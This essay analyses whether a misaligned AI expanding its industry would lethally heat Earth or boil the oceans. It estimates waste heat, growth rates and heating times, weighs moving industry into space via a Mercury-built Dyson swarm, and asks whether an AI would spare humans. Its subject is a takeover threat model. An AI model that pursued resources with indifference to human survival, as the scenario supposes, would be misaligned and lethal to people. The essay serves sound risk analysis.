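This limit allows more heating than it seems to. The heat a planet can shed grows with the fourth power of its temperature, T_C, so the useful power is proportional to T_C^4 × (1 − T_C/T_H), which peaks when T_C is four fifths of the hot side's temperature, T_H. With T_H at 2,000 K, an AI that cared only about useful power would let Earth heat up to 1,600 K. If it wanted as much computing as possible, it would stop at three quarters of T_H, or 1,500 K, because the minimum heat for erasing a bit rises in proportion to temperature. The errors that Freitas expected in hot nanomachines would lower the best temperature further, probably by hundreds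 of degrees.

On a dry, airless Earth, then, premises 3 and 4 are compatible over a wide range. Earth's water narrows that range. Once the oceans are evaporating without limit, the surface can't hold steady at 460 K, because steam limits how much heat escapes until the surface reaches about 1,400 K and radiates at wavelengths that water vapour lets through. The factory planet in the Sable story, too hot for people but cool enough for machines, could last only if industry stayed below the runaway threshold or the AI found a way round the steam, such as raising radiators above the clouds or stripping off the atmosphere. Freitas estimates that an Earth without air could shed an extra 2 × 10^16 watts at today's average temperature. The resources needed for such projects count under premise 5.

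The 1,400 K figure comes from 1980s models, and newer work suggests it may be too high. *Characterizing the Radiative-Convective Structure of Dense Rocky Planet Atmospheres* (2025) finds that steam absorbs so much near-infrared light partway up the atmosphere that the air near the ground can stop churning. In some atmospheres, this leaves the surface cooler than the classic models predict. The correction may matter less for waste heat, because factories on the ground would warm the air from below and set it churning again.

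Heat would kill people long before it impaired the machines, so the machines' heat limit barely weakens the case for lethal warming. It is a much stronger objection to literal boiling, because the AI would have to keep its industry on Earth while the surface climbed towards a temperature at which diamond burns in air and its power plants have lost most of their efficiency.

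## How fast: the time estimates

An AI could boil the oceans only if it kept its industry on Earth for long enough, so the case for literal boiling depends on how long each stage would take. Published figures range from hours to a thousand years, largely because they measure different things. The debate runs together four quantities:

- the date at which machines start building industry without human labour
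- the growth time, from that date until industry gives off a lethal amount of heat
- the heating time, which the air and oceans need to warm or boil at a given power
- the time gained, meaning how much sooner the AI reaches its larger goals if it ignores the heating of Earth

For example, a guess that an AI would save a few days by ignoring the heat does not mean that the oceans could boil in a few days.

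### The starting date

In a forum exchange about the origin of the phrase "boiling the oceans", one commenter defended a thousandfold rise in energy use by recalling that Daniel Kokotajlo expected it in the 2030s. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit. His forecast dates from 2023, when Habryka asked three forecasters in *AI Timelines* in what year humanity or its descendants would use a thousand times as much energy. Kokotajlo's median was 2031. Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch, gave 2177. Erdil said he was sceptical of arguments with wild conclusions, because he could tell a compelling story for such a rise and another against it. Kokotajlo thought that building models and arguing over them was a better guide than this kind of suspicion.

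Kokotajlo later split the 2031 estimate into steps. He expected AI that matches people around 2027, superintelligence within a year of that, and a self-copying robot economy within about three more years. Energy use would pass the thousandfold mark around then or shortly afterwards. A thousandfold rise takes ten doublings, so a three-year rise means doubling every three or four months on average. He has since moved his dates later. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, says his median for superintelligence is 2029 and that he gives a 10–20% chance to a long plateau in AI progress. If the later steps still take as long, energy use would pass the thousandfold mark in 2032 or a little later.

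Others disagree about whether the starting date will ever come. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen.

### How fast industry could grow

Most published estimates of how long the growth would take extrapolate from human economies, and they depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner estimated that waste heat would warm Earth by 1 K by about 2050 if energy use grew by 7% a year. In *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) redid the calculation with growth rates of 2% to 2.6% and estimated that warming would reach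 12 K between 2300 and 2400. The larger amount of warming accounts for little of the difference between these dates, because at 7% growth warming would rise from 1 K to 12 K in only 34 years.

Nachtrieb and Smith express the same dependence in a formula:

t = k/r

Here t is the time in years, r is the yearly growth rate, and k is the natural logarithm of the factor by which energy use has to grow. For their boiling limit, about 22,000 times present use, k is 10, so the formula gives about 470 years at the historical rate of 2.1% and 67 years at 15%.

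The 15% is the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, which was only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. The 67-year estimate applies that rate to all energy use, so it starts from far more energy than AI uses today. If AI's own consumption, about 1.7 exajoules a year, grows at 15% until it alone reaches the boiling limit, the time is a little over a century.

None of these rates describes an economy that can manufacture its own workers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast such an economy could grow. He starts with US government tables that record what each industry buys from every other. He adds the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself if it reinvested everything it made. The result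 is roughly one doubling a year.

His more technical post, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, builds up the estimate in stages. With free labour and factories running around the clock, apart from normal downtime, output grows at 0.85 a year, which means a doubling about every ten months. Several costs then lower the rate:

- Robots at $30,000 each, plus the computing to run them, reduce it to 0.79.
- Poorer ores and the switch away from fossil fuels reduce it to 0.70.
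- Waiting for equipment and buildings reduces it to 0.59, or one doubling every 1.2 years.

If every plant ran every hour of the week, the doubling time would fall to nine months. If people also consumed part of the output, it would be 1.2 years if the plants ran constantly and 2.2 years if they did not. Binder notes that other estimates for a fully automated economy fall in the same range, including one from 2025 by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought.

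These growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, against about 1% in the United States today. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time and two more to double again. Robot production is further behind. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* puts the present doubling time at about three years and finds that output cannot grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of precision gearing parts currently limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, roughly thirty times what manufacturers make now.

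If all energy use followed Binder's path for electricity, it would reach four times its present level after six years. Reaching a thousand times the present level would take eight more doublings at 1.2 years each, or just under ten years, for a total of about sixteen years. An economy that began this expansion in 2030 would reach the edge of lethal warming around 2046. This assumes that the whole world takes part. The United States uses about 15% of the world's energy, so an expansion confined to American industry would need nearly three more doublings, which would add about three years.

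The example also needs a source of energy that Binder does not assume. He holds technology fixed apart from automation, and today's technology could not supply a thousand times present energy use for long. Fossil fuels and uranium would soon run out, and ordinary solar panels would have to cover the entire globe, including the oceans. The last few doublings therefore require fusion or sunlight collected in space. A superintelligence might well develop fusion by then and find faster ways to build everything else, but Binder's tables are not evidence for either. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is.

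Estimates of much faster growth rely on analogies with living things. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, that a robot economy could in principle double every few weeks and possibly every few hours, since grass doubles in weeks and algae in hours using little more than sunlight and water. He offered this as an upper bound, and conceded that fast copying may get harder for larger things. For the early build-up he relied on the American economy in the Second World War, when car factories switched to making bombers, and guessed that superintelligences could manage such a conversion about five times faster. He based the factor of five on how far the best industrialists outperform ordinary ones, which is thin evidence. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and William MacAskill, also discusses the case for weekly doublings. It describes a sequence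 in which AI first directs human workers, then runs machines that copy themselves, and finally builds things atom by atom. If growth follows that sequence, the doubling time would shorten along the way, so no single figure would describe the whole expansion.

### How long the oceans take to heat

The heating time is the energy needed divided by the power of the industry. Bringing the oceans to 100 °C takes 5 × 10^26 joules, and turning them to steam takes 4 × 10^27. The table also gives times for the air, using Freitas's figure for its heat capacity, and for the top 75 metres of the sea, which wind and waves keep mixed.

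| Waste heat | Air warms by 12 K | Top 75 m of ocean warms by 12 K | Whole ocean reaches 100 °C | Whole ocean turns to steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^16 W (1,000 times present energy use) | 5 weeks | 2 years | Not at this power | Not at this power |
| 1.2 × 10^17 W (equal to absorbed sunlight) | 6 days | 4 months | 130 years | 1,000 years |
| 1.2 × 10^20 W (1,000 times absorbed sunlight) | 9 minutes | 3 hours | 7 weeks | 1 year |

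These times are minimums, because they assume that no extra heat escapes to space and that all the heat stays in the layer being warmed. Escaping heat makes the biggest difference in the top row, where the planet would settle at a new temperature below the runaway threshold and the last few degrees of warming would take far longer than the table shows. In the middle row, escaping heat could lengthen the 130 years to about 180, since an atmosphere full of water vapour can radiate at most about 300 watts per square metre.

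If waste heat equaled absorbed sunlight, people could face lethal heat within weeks or months, while the oceans would take more than a century just to reach 100 °C. Land would warm faster than the sea because the ground stores little heat.

If an industry's power kept doubling, about half of all the heat it had released would come from the most recent doubling period, so a fast-growing industry could boil the oceans much sooner than one that stayed at its starting power. The next table gives the time to reach a thousand times present energy use at a steady doubling time, and the further time until the accumulated heat could vaporise the oceans.

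| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Time to 1,000 times present use | Further time until the oceans are steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 years | *The AI Industrial Explosion*, with consumption | 22 years | 24 years |
| 1.2 years | The same model, with everything reinvested | 12 years | 14 years |
| 9 months | The same model, with plants always running | 7.5 years | 9 years |
| 3 weeks | Kokotajlo's comparison with grass | 7 months | 11 months |
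| 6 hours | Kokotajlo's comparison with algae | 2.5 days | 6 days |

The last column assumes that all the growth happens on Earth and that the machines heat the deep sea as readily as the surface. It leaves out heat lost to space, which would be small compared with the industry's output for most of that time.

Boiling the oceans within days would therefore require industry to double every few hours and keep doing so at planetary scale. At the end of the six days in the bottom row, the industry would be giving off 1.3 × 10^23 watts, about a million times the sunlight Earth absorbs. At 10 kilowatts per kilogram, its machines would weigh 1.3 × 10^19 kilograms. Even the least carbon-rich designs that Freitas lists are a fifth carbon, so they would need about a quarter of all the carbon he counts in the top 50 kilometres of rock, and the industry would have to mine half of that in its last six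 hours. Algae can double in hours, but only while they have light and nutrients, and a bloom runs out of both long before it fills an ocean.

To vaporise the oceans in three days, an industry that had stopped growing would have to release heat at about 130,000 times the rate at which Earth absorbs sunlight. Boiling them over months or years requires less extreme assumptions, but the estimates of months still assume that industry doubles in size every few weeks, which no industry has come close to doing.

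### How much time the AI would gain

The shortest time estimates in the debate are for how much keeping Earth livable enough for people would delay an AI. In his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that the delay would be "more like a month than a year". He said that the views he associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he found implausible, would suggest hours or days. He gave no calculation and said that the delay depends a lot on how fast AI and industry develop.

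A commenter in the forum exchange about boiling oceans guessed that letting them boil would save virtually no time. The commenter's median estimate was "several days", with a few months plausible and several years as the upper limit. These figures, too, are guesses about how quickly an AI could build an industrial base in space.

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated how much an AI would delay its industrial expansion by keeping people alive, and how much by sparing the planet. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he calls low-effort and very speculative, he put the first delay at probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. The AI could keep people alive without keeping Earth livable. It could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, pause if necessary while it moved people into them, and then resume expanding, even if that meant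 boiling the oceans. In a reply to a reader, Greenblatt estimated that sparing Earth itself, by doing more of the growth in space, would cause a delay of less than three years, and probably less than one.

Greenblatt's and Christiano's one-month estimates therefore cover different outcomes. In Christiano's, the AI keeps the planet habitable, whereas in Greenblatt's it may ruin the planet and keep people indoors. Greenblatt's likely range for sparing the planet extends to a year, so he may expect a considerably longer delay than Christiano does.

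The same delay also sets the AI back more when industry grows faster. A one-month delay leaves industry about 5% smaller than it would otherwise have been at any given moment if it doubles every 1.2 years, and well under half the size if it doubles every three weeks. But faster growth would also shorten the delay, because the AI could more quickly build what it needs to leave the planet. This helps explain why Christiano gave the shortest figures for the views on which progress is most sudden.

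The closest thing to a published calculation of the time gained is Freitas's table for robots eating the biosphere. By ignoring the heat, the robots would save about a year and a half on their last doubling. Later guesses are mostly shorter because an AI could also put its new factories in space, while Freitas's robots have to stay on Earth and either run hot or work slowly.

The table groups the published estimates by what they measure. Published versions of the AI argument don't estimate how long it would take to heat the oceans, so the two rows on heating time come from the division above.

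| Quantity | Estimate | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | Superintelligence in 2029 | Kokotajlo, reported by Rodriguez | Personal median |
| Starting date | AI that can do without people nearly imminent, or perhaps never | Cotra and Lee | Judgement about robots and skills |
| Start and growth together | 1,000 times the energy use by 2031 (Kokotajlo) or 2177 (Erdil) | Habryka | Personal medians from 2023 |
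| Growth time, human economy | Waste heat rivals sunlight in under 200 years | Budyko | Growth rates of the 1960s |
| Growth time, human economy | 12 K of warming between 2300 and 2400 | Mullan and Haqq-Misra | 2–2.6% growth a year |
| Growth time, human economy | Waste heat equals absorbed sunlight in about 400 years, with boiling soon after | Murphy | 2.3% growth a year |
| Growth time, human economy | Earth uninhabitable in under about 1,000 years, counted from 1800 | Balbi and Lingam | About 1% growth a year or more |
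| Growth time, AI demand | Boiling point in 67 years | Nachtrieb and Smith's formula | 15% growth a year in all energy use |
| Growth time, robot economy | Doubling every 9 months to 2.2 years | *The AI Industrial Explosion* | US industry tables, no new technology |
| Growth time, robot economy | Doubling every few weeks, possibly every few hours | Kokotajlo, speaking to 80,000 Hours | Comparison with grass and algae |
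| Heating time | 130 years to 100 °C, 1,000 years to steam | None | Constant power equal to absorbed sunlight |
| Heating time | 7 weeks to 100 °C, 1 year to steam | None | Constant power of 1,000 times absorbed sunlight |
| Time gained over keeping Earth livable | Nearer a month than a year; hours or days on views he rejects | Christiano, under *But why would the AI kill us?* | Guess |
| Time gained by boiling the oceans | Several days, possibly a few months | Forum commenter | Guess |
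| Time gained over keeping people alive | Probably under a month, very likely under a year | Greenblatt, for Redwood Research | Guess, allowing for shelters |
| Time gained over sparing Earth | Under three years, probably under one | Greenblatt, in a reply to a reader | Guess, with more growth in space |

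## The objection that industry would move into space

Earth is a poor site for a very large industry, because a planet of fixed size can shed more heat only by getting hotter. In space, an AI could add radiators along with its machines, and it would have the Sun's whole output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Heat engines on Earth could supply at most about 4 × 10^19 watts of useful power with their hot side at 2,000 K and the ground at 1,600 K, which is about a ten-millionth of the Sun's output. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible would have to leave Earth sooner or later, and critics of the scenario expect it to leave before its waste heat does much harm.

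In *Welfare Biology and AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Drescher (2026) gives physical reasons for industry to leave Earth. Earth's nuclear fuel could match the Sun's output for only about a day. Drescher writes that releasing even 1% of that output on Earth would destroy the surface within days. This understates the speed, since that much power could vaporise the oceans in under twenty minutes. Solar collectors surrounding the Sun at Mercury's distance could radiate heat from an area some 80 million times Earth's surface. Drescher concludes that once energy demand goes much above today's, physical limits rather than preference would favour the collectors.

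The objection holds for an industry on the scale of the Sun, but heat would not force machines off Earth at anywhere near today's energy use. Drescher calculates that 1.7 × 10^15 watts, about 90 times present use, would warm Earth by 0.7 K. That would hardly affect machines, and neither would the 12 K of warming that makes large regions unlivable for people. For a power plant with its hot side at 2,000 K, surroundings 12 K warmer lower the maximum efficiency by about half a percentage point. At 60,000 times present use, a dry Earth would reach 460 K, and the plant's maximum efficiency would fall only from 86% to 77%. People would die long before the heat gave an indifferent AI much reason to move its industry into space.

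But space also offers constant sunlight, which can supply power without a fusion reactor. An AI that had not mastered fusion would therefore have more reason to leave Earth. How soon it left would depend mainly on how fast it could build industry elsewhere.

### Taking Mercury apart

The usual estimate comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of aliens. The paper argues that about six hours of the Sun's output could launch probes to every galaxy within reach, and proposes collecting that energy with a Dyson swarm of thin mirrors made from the planet Mercury. The preprint contains the full calculation, which the published article cuts to a paragraph.

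They made five assumptions:

- The first power source is one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that collectors catch reaches Mercury as usable power.
- A tenth of this power throws material into space, at about nine million joules per kilogram. The rest goes into processing or is lost.
- Turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
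- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

On these assumptions, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

The swarm is completed so suddenly because each collector helps to build hundreds more. At Mercury's distance, a square kilometre of collectors supplies about 3 billion watts of usable power. A tenth of that power can launch 33 kilograms off the planet every second, or about 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of this material, at 3.92 kilograms per square metre, is enough for roughly 670 square kilometres of new collectors. Growing from one square kilometre to the 4.2 × 10^16 needed to surround the Sun takes about six such rounds, and after five the swarm is still well under 1% complete.

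Most of the assumptions therefore have little effect on the total. If each round yielded half as much, the project would take only three or four years longer. The length of the cycle matters far more. On the paper's figures, a six-month cycle would shorten the project to around five years, not the roughly three that one forum commenter guessed, because a shorter cycle also leaves less time to lift material.

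Five years per cycle may be cautious for a superintelligence, but Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation is optimistic in treating energy as the only limit on mining and assuming that the factories, launchers and robots keep up. They call their method exploratory engineering, the study of machines that known physics allows but nobody can yet build. Their work shows that physics permits the project, but it is weaker evidence about how long the project would take.

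The blogger thequantummilkman criticises this part of the paper in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, and heat is a serious problem even on Mercury. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, or 1.4 × 10^22 watts over four years. If the launchers lost 1% of that power as heat at the surface, Mercury's surface would have to reach about 2,400 K to radiate it away, hot enough to melt iron. The AI could let the departing rock carry heat with it. A kilogram of rock heated by 1,000 K holds about a million joules, roughly a tenth of the energy needed to launch it, so this could work if the launchers were very efficient and most of the processing took place in orbit. Otherwise the last stage would take much longer than four years.

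This difficulty does little to support the boiling-oceans scenario, because it arises so late. Around the fifteenth year, the swarm would already supply about 2 × 10^16 watts, a thousand times the world's present energy use. Even if all that power became heat on Mercury, it would add far less heat than the planet already absorbs from sunlight.

### What has to leave Earth first

An AI would have to launch some starting equipment from Earth, and the objection is weaker if those launches would themselves overheat the planet. At the swarm's weight per square metre, the first square kilometre of panels would weigh about 4,000 tonnes, and the mining machines and factories could weigh far more. One forum commenter assumed a starting colony of a million tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg assume 30 grams for the self-copying machines that their probes carry to other galaxies, with an upper bound of 500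 tonnes. The upper bound comes from a 1980 design by Freitas that would take 500 years to copy itself, so light equipment would not necessarily multiply quickly.

Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study of plans to run AI computers in orbit, reports that SpaceX's Starship rocket burns about 4,500 tonnes of propellant to put 150 to 200 tonnes into orbit. Burning that much methane and oxygen releases roughly 5 × 10^13 joules. If every 150-tonne load delivered to Mercury took a hundred launches, nearly all of them carrying propellant for the trip, a million-tonne colony would take about 670,000 launches. Those launches would release about 33 exajoules, which is around 5% of the energy the world uses in a year and too little to cause measurable warming.

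Launch capacity would be a tighter limit than heat. In the slower of Forethought's two scenarios, 18 Starships make about 1,095 launches in 2031. At that pace, sending the panels alone would take two or three years, and sending the million-tonne colony six centuries. A self-copying robot economy could build a much larger fleet, but it would first need to grow on Earth for a while. None of this requires close to a thousand times present energy use, so an AI could start leaving long before its waste heat became lethal.

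Orbital data centres have rarely come up in this debate. A reader, apparently Drescher, asked in a comment on Forethought's newsletter how the analysis compared with taking Mercury apart, and linked to the post about the swarm. The study supports one part of the objection, finding that cooling computers in orbit is manageable and would account for only 2–5% of a data centre's cost. But the lightweight radiators it describes shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram. To shed 2 × 10^16 watts, an AI would need about 60 to 120 billion tonnes of them, dozens of times the weight of the molecular machines that could use that much power. On Earth, the air and sea would carry the heat away without radiators.

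### Building in both places

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the AI starts on Earth and would lose time by leaving the planet's resources alone. In a forum exchange, one commenter compared the AI to people, who dig mines in Australia although the asteroid belt holds far more metal. The commenter argued that cheap spaceflight would not necessarily change this, because a superintelligence would find mining on Earth easier too. Another participant pointed out that an AI could go to space and also stay on Earth.

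Industry on Earth has a large head start over industry in space. The world uses about 20 trillion watts today, while Armstrong and Sandberg's first array on Mercury supplies 3 billion. Mercury's supply would have to double nearly thirteen times to match the world's present use, while Earth's use would reach a thousand times its present level after only ten doublings. If industry grew equally fast in both places, Earth would become dangerously hot before Mercury's industry used as much energy as the world does now.

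Industry on Earth and the swarm might not grow equally fast. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures imply that the number of collectors doubles about every six months, while the robot economy in Binder's model doubles every 1.2 years if everything is reinvested. At those rates, both Earth and the swarm would reach the thousandfold mark in roughly 12 to 16 years if the Mercury project began at once. But an AI that could build that quickly on Mercury could probably also outpace Binder's model on Earth, where it would already have mines, factories and air to cool them. Starting with a larger array would help Mercury catch up, but would require many more launches.

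Even if space is a better place to build, the AI might keep building on Earth. It would stop only if each new factory on Earth used up equipment or effort that would be more useful in space. That is plausible once the space industry is large, but much less so while it consists of a few mines and launchers.

### What a Dyson swarm would do to Earth

People on Earth would still be in danger if the AI moved its industry into space early. A complete swarm of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun would block sunlight from reaching Earth. Drescher expects photosynthesis to stop, the surface to freeze within months and the oceans to freeze over centuries. On Drescher's reading of the Mercury schedule, sunlight stays almost unchanged for 27 years, falls by a few percent in the next year and mostly disappears over the last two or three years. Most of the loss would probably come a few years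 later, because material leaving Mercury in the last four years still needs five more years to become collectors.

Drescher's scenario of a frozen Earth leaves out the infrared radiation the swarm would emit, which could replace the lost sunlight if the collectors radiated it evenly in all directions. The table compares five cases, using the simple energy balance and today's greenhouse effect.

| What the swarm does | Sunlight on Earth | Power Earth has to shed (W/m²) | Average surface temperature |
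|---|---|---|---|
| No swarm | Normal | 238 | 15 °C |
| Blocks the Sun, radiates evenly | None | 340 | 42 °C |
| Blocks the Sun, aims all infrared away from Earth | None | About 0.09, from Earth's interior | About −240 °C in the long run |
| Leaves a gap, radiates evenly | Normal | 578 | 86 °C |
| Leaves a gap, aims all infrared away from Earth | Normal | 238 | 15 °C |

The temperatures in the second and fourth rows are probably too high, because much of the infrared would never reach the ground. With no greenhouse effect, they would be 5 °C and 45 °C. The temperature in the second row might suit people, but plants would die in the dark, so people would have to grow food under lamps.

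A gap for sunlight would make Earth hotter unless the AI also dealt with the infrared. A reader raised this problem in a comment on a post by Yudkowsky, and suggested directing the infrared away or putting a shield above Earth. In the fourth row, Earth would have to shed almost twice the 300 watts per square metre at which a runaway greenhouse begins. The comparison is rough, because air that absorbs infrared high up can radiate it straight back to space. Even so, an AI that left a gap for sunlight without dealing with the infrared might boil the oceans even if it ran no industry on Earth.

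The danger also depends on where the swarm is. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports on a study by Ian Marius Peters of the Helmholtz Institute Erlangen-Nürnberg, who found spheres of solar panels inside Earth's orbit impractical, partly because the panels get too hot to work well. An AI with the same problem might build beyond Earth's orbit and enclose Earth in hot collectors. Mirrors that feed heat engines, as in the Mercury plan, tolerate high temperatures better than solar panels do.

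### The price of a gap

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) responds to people who expect an AI to leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the sky, so an AI that let Earth keep its sunlight would give up that fraction of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but his wealth alone gives him no reason to pay.

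Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that people could trade for the sunlight. Under the economic law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But the law does not guarantee that people could make goods worth more to the AI than what it could do with the same sunlight.

Some readers objected that Arnault does give money to charity, and that an AI might care about people slightly. Yudkowsky was rebutting only the inference from "the Solar System is large" to "the AI will leave us alone", and he is right that it fails. His post was not meant to settle whether an AI would give up a small share of its resources for people's sake. The post supports the claim that moving industry into space may not save people, but it doesn't mention fusion plants or waste heat on Earth, so it doesn't show that industry on Earth would overheat the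 planet.

The figure of 4.5 × 10^-10 is Earth's share of the Sun's light, which a reader confirmed with a short calculation. The gap would have to cover a much larger share of the sphere of collectors, because the Sun is a wide disc rather than a point. At Mercury's distance, a hole covering 4.5 × 10^-10 of the sphere would be about 5,000 kilometres across, and only one thirty-thousandth of the Sun's disc would be visible from Earth through it. To let in full sunlight, the hole would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across, or 1.4 × 10^-5 of the sphere. In Yudkowsky's comparison, this raises the amount from $77 to about $2 million. The AI could recover nearly all of the loss by placing more collectors farther out to catch the light that misses Earth.

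The hole also has to follow Earth around the Sun. Drescher offers two designs:

- **An empty band.** The AI puts no collectors anywhere on the ring that the gap sweeps out in a year. Drescher's figure for the lost area is 4 × 10^-5 of the sphere, but allowing for the Sun's width raises it to about 0.7%.
- **Dodging.** Each collector has sensors and thrusters, and moves aside when it is about to come between Earth and the Sun.

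The band could not stay empty if the collectors were in ordinary orbits, because every orbit around the Sun either lies in the plane of Earth's orbit or crosses it twice. The AI would instead need sheets so light that the pressure of sunlight could hold them up against the Sun's gravity. Even a perfect mirror could weigh no more than about 1.5 grams per square metre, some 2,500 times less than the collectors in the Mercury plan.

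Keeping collectors out of Earth's sunlight would probably be easier than controlling the infrared. With collectors spread evenly around the Sun, each would drift into the gap only about once in thirty years. Drescher warns that the gap would slowly close as collectors failed and drifted, so keeping it open would take constant upkeep. But the AI would have to steer the collectors anyway. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) describes the astronomer Brian Lacki's finding that the collectors in an abandoned Dyson swarm would start to collide surprisingly soon once nothing was guiding them. An AI that already tracked every collector to prevent collisions could keep the gap open with little extra work.

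### Boiling and lethal warming

The prospect of industry in space greatly weakens the case for literal boiling. If industry on Earth doubled every 1.2 years, it would pass a thousand times present energy use after 12 years. It would then have to grow for 14 more years, or nearly twelve doublings, before it had released enough heat to vaporise the oceans, while the planet became too hot for the machines themselves. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm, if the AI had started it at the same time, would probably have overtaken Earth's industry by then. An AI might still boil the sea by using it as a quick source of coolant, or by letting a swarm's infrared radiation fall on Earth, but it would not need to do so merely to keep growing.

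Lethal warming is harder to rule out, since it takes only ten doublings of today's energy use and the heat would barely affect the machines. At a hundred times present use, Earth would be about 1 K warmer. At a thousand times, the direct warming would be about 11 K, before any feedback from water vapour. To keep Earth livable, the AI would have to move nearly all new construction into space between those two points, which are about four years apart if energy use doubles every 1.2 years.

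## The objection that the heating period is short and gains little time

An AI that had already started building in space might have most of its industry there within a few years, or even months, of its factories on Earth becoming dangerous. Some critics conclude that people could survive such a short heating period. Others conclude that the AI would gain so little by heating Earth that even a slight reason to spare people would stop it. Critics often raise these objections together, but the first depends on how fast Earth warms and cools, and the second depends on what the AI wants.

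### Why a short heating period can still kill

The oceans would give people some protection at first. At a thousand times present energy use, the top 75 metres of the sea would take at least two years to warm by 12 K, so an industry that reached that size and left Earth a few weeks later might do limited harm.

But an industry still growing would not stay at that size. If it doubled every three weeks, it would release enough heat to warm the top of the sea by 12 K within four months of passing the thousandfold mark. If it doubled every 1.2 years, the same warming would take a year and a half or more. Land would warm sooner in both cases.

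The surface would also stay hot after industry stopped. If every factory shut down once the surface had warmed by 12 K, the upper ocean would take more than a year to lose half of the extra heat, according to the simple energy balance, and water vapour would slow the cooling further. Extreme humid heat can kill a person within hours, and most of the survivors would starve after a year without harvests. A brief heating period therefore saves people only if industry leaves before the surface has warmed much, or if people have food and somewhere cool to live.

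### What a delay would cost the AI

The objection about the AI's motives is harder to answer. Christiano guessed in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?* that the extra resources an AI could get by killing people are between a billionth and a trillionth of the total.

The figure is small because the reachable universe is so large. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, which carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Light leaving Earth today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away. That radius shrinks by about one light year a year, and since volume grows with the cube of the radius, the reachable region loses about three parts in 16.5 billion of its volume each year. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's future, puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year. He argues that this relative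 loss is what matters, so receding galaxies are a poor reason for humanity to rush into space.

At that rate, a month's delay means a loss of one part in 60 billion. Christiano's range of losses, from a trillionth to a billionth, corresponds to delays of just under two days to five years, which includes the month or so that he thought likely. Stars also burn fuel while the AI waits, but the Sun uses only about one part in 75 billion of its hydrogen each year, so most of the loss comes from the receding galaxies.

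According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI would lose these galaxies by leaving Earth alone. If it cared only about matter and energy, it would refuse to give up even one part in 60 billion. But the loss is small enough that a weak competing motive might outweigh it.

### Where a slight motive could come from

Christiano argued that people spend more than a trillionth of their resources on things they barely care about. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would pay far more than that to preserve the environment, avoid killing strangers, or respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expected an AI's preferences to be messy as well, and he knew of no plausible account of an AI's psychology that would justify confidence that it cared nothing for the civilisation that built it. He could accept an estimate of 50%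 for the chance that an AI would care a little, but he thought 10% was too low.

An AI that did not care about people might still spare them if someone else rewarded it for doing so. For example, it might one day meet aliens willing to trade for living humans. In more exotic proposals, the parties never meet. A civilisation that kept control of its own AIs could simulate AIs that believe they have just defeated their makers, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind. If it thought it had a one-in-a-million chance of a reward worth a ten-thousandth of the reachable universe, the expected reward would be six times what it would lose by waiting a month.

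Christiano also mentions "evidential cooperation in large worlds" (ECL), the idea that an agent who treats others well gains evidence that similar agents elsewhere do the same, including agents whose behaviour matters to it. Soares replied that ECL had looked like mumbo-jumbo whenever he tried to examine it closely. Other critics point out that people can offer an AI something in such a trade only if some humans, somewhere, succeed in controlling their AIs. The argument therefore depends partly on success at the task that has failed in this scenario.

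Greenblatt, in notes for Redwood Research, estimated how likely such motives are to save people from industrial expansion if misaligned AIs take over. He thought it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 20% likely that a small motive would not be enough. Multiplying 85% by the remaining 80% gives a 68% chance that the motive exists and is enough, which he rounded to 70%. He also allowed for perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, but this changed the result only slightly. In a reply to a reader, he guessed that about 60% of his case rested on trade and 40% on AIs caring about people for their own sake.

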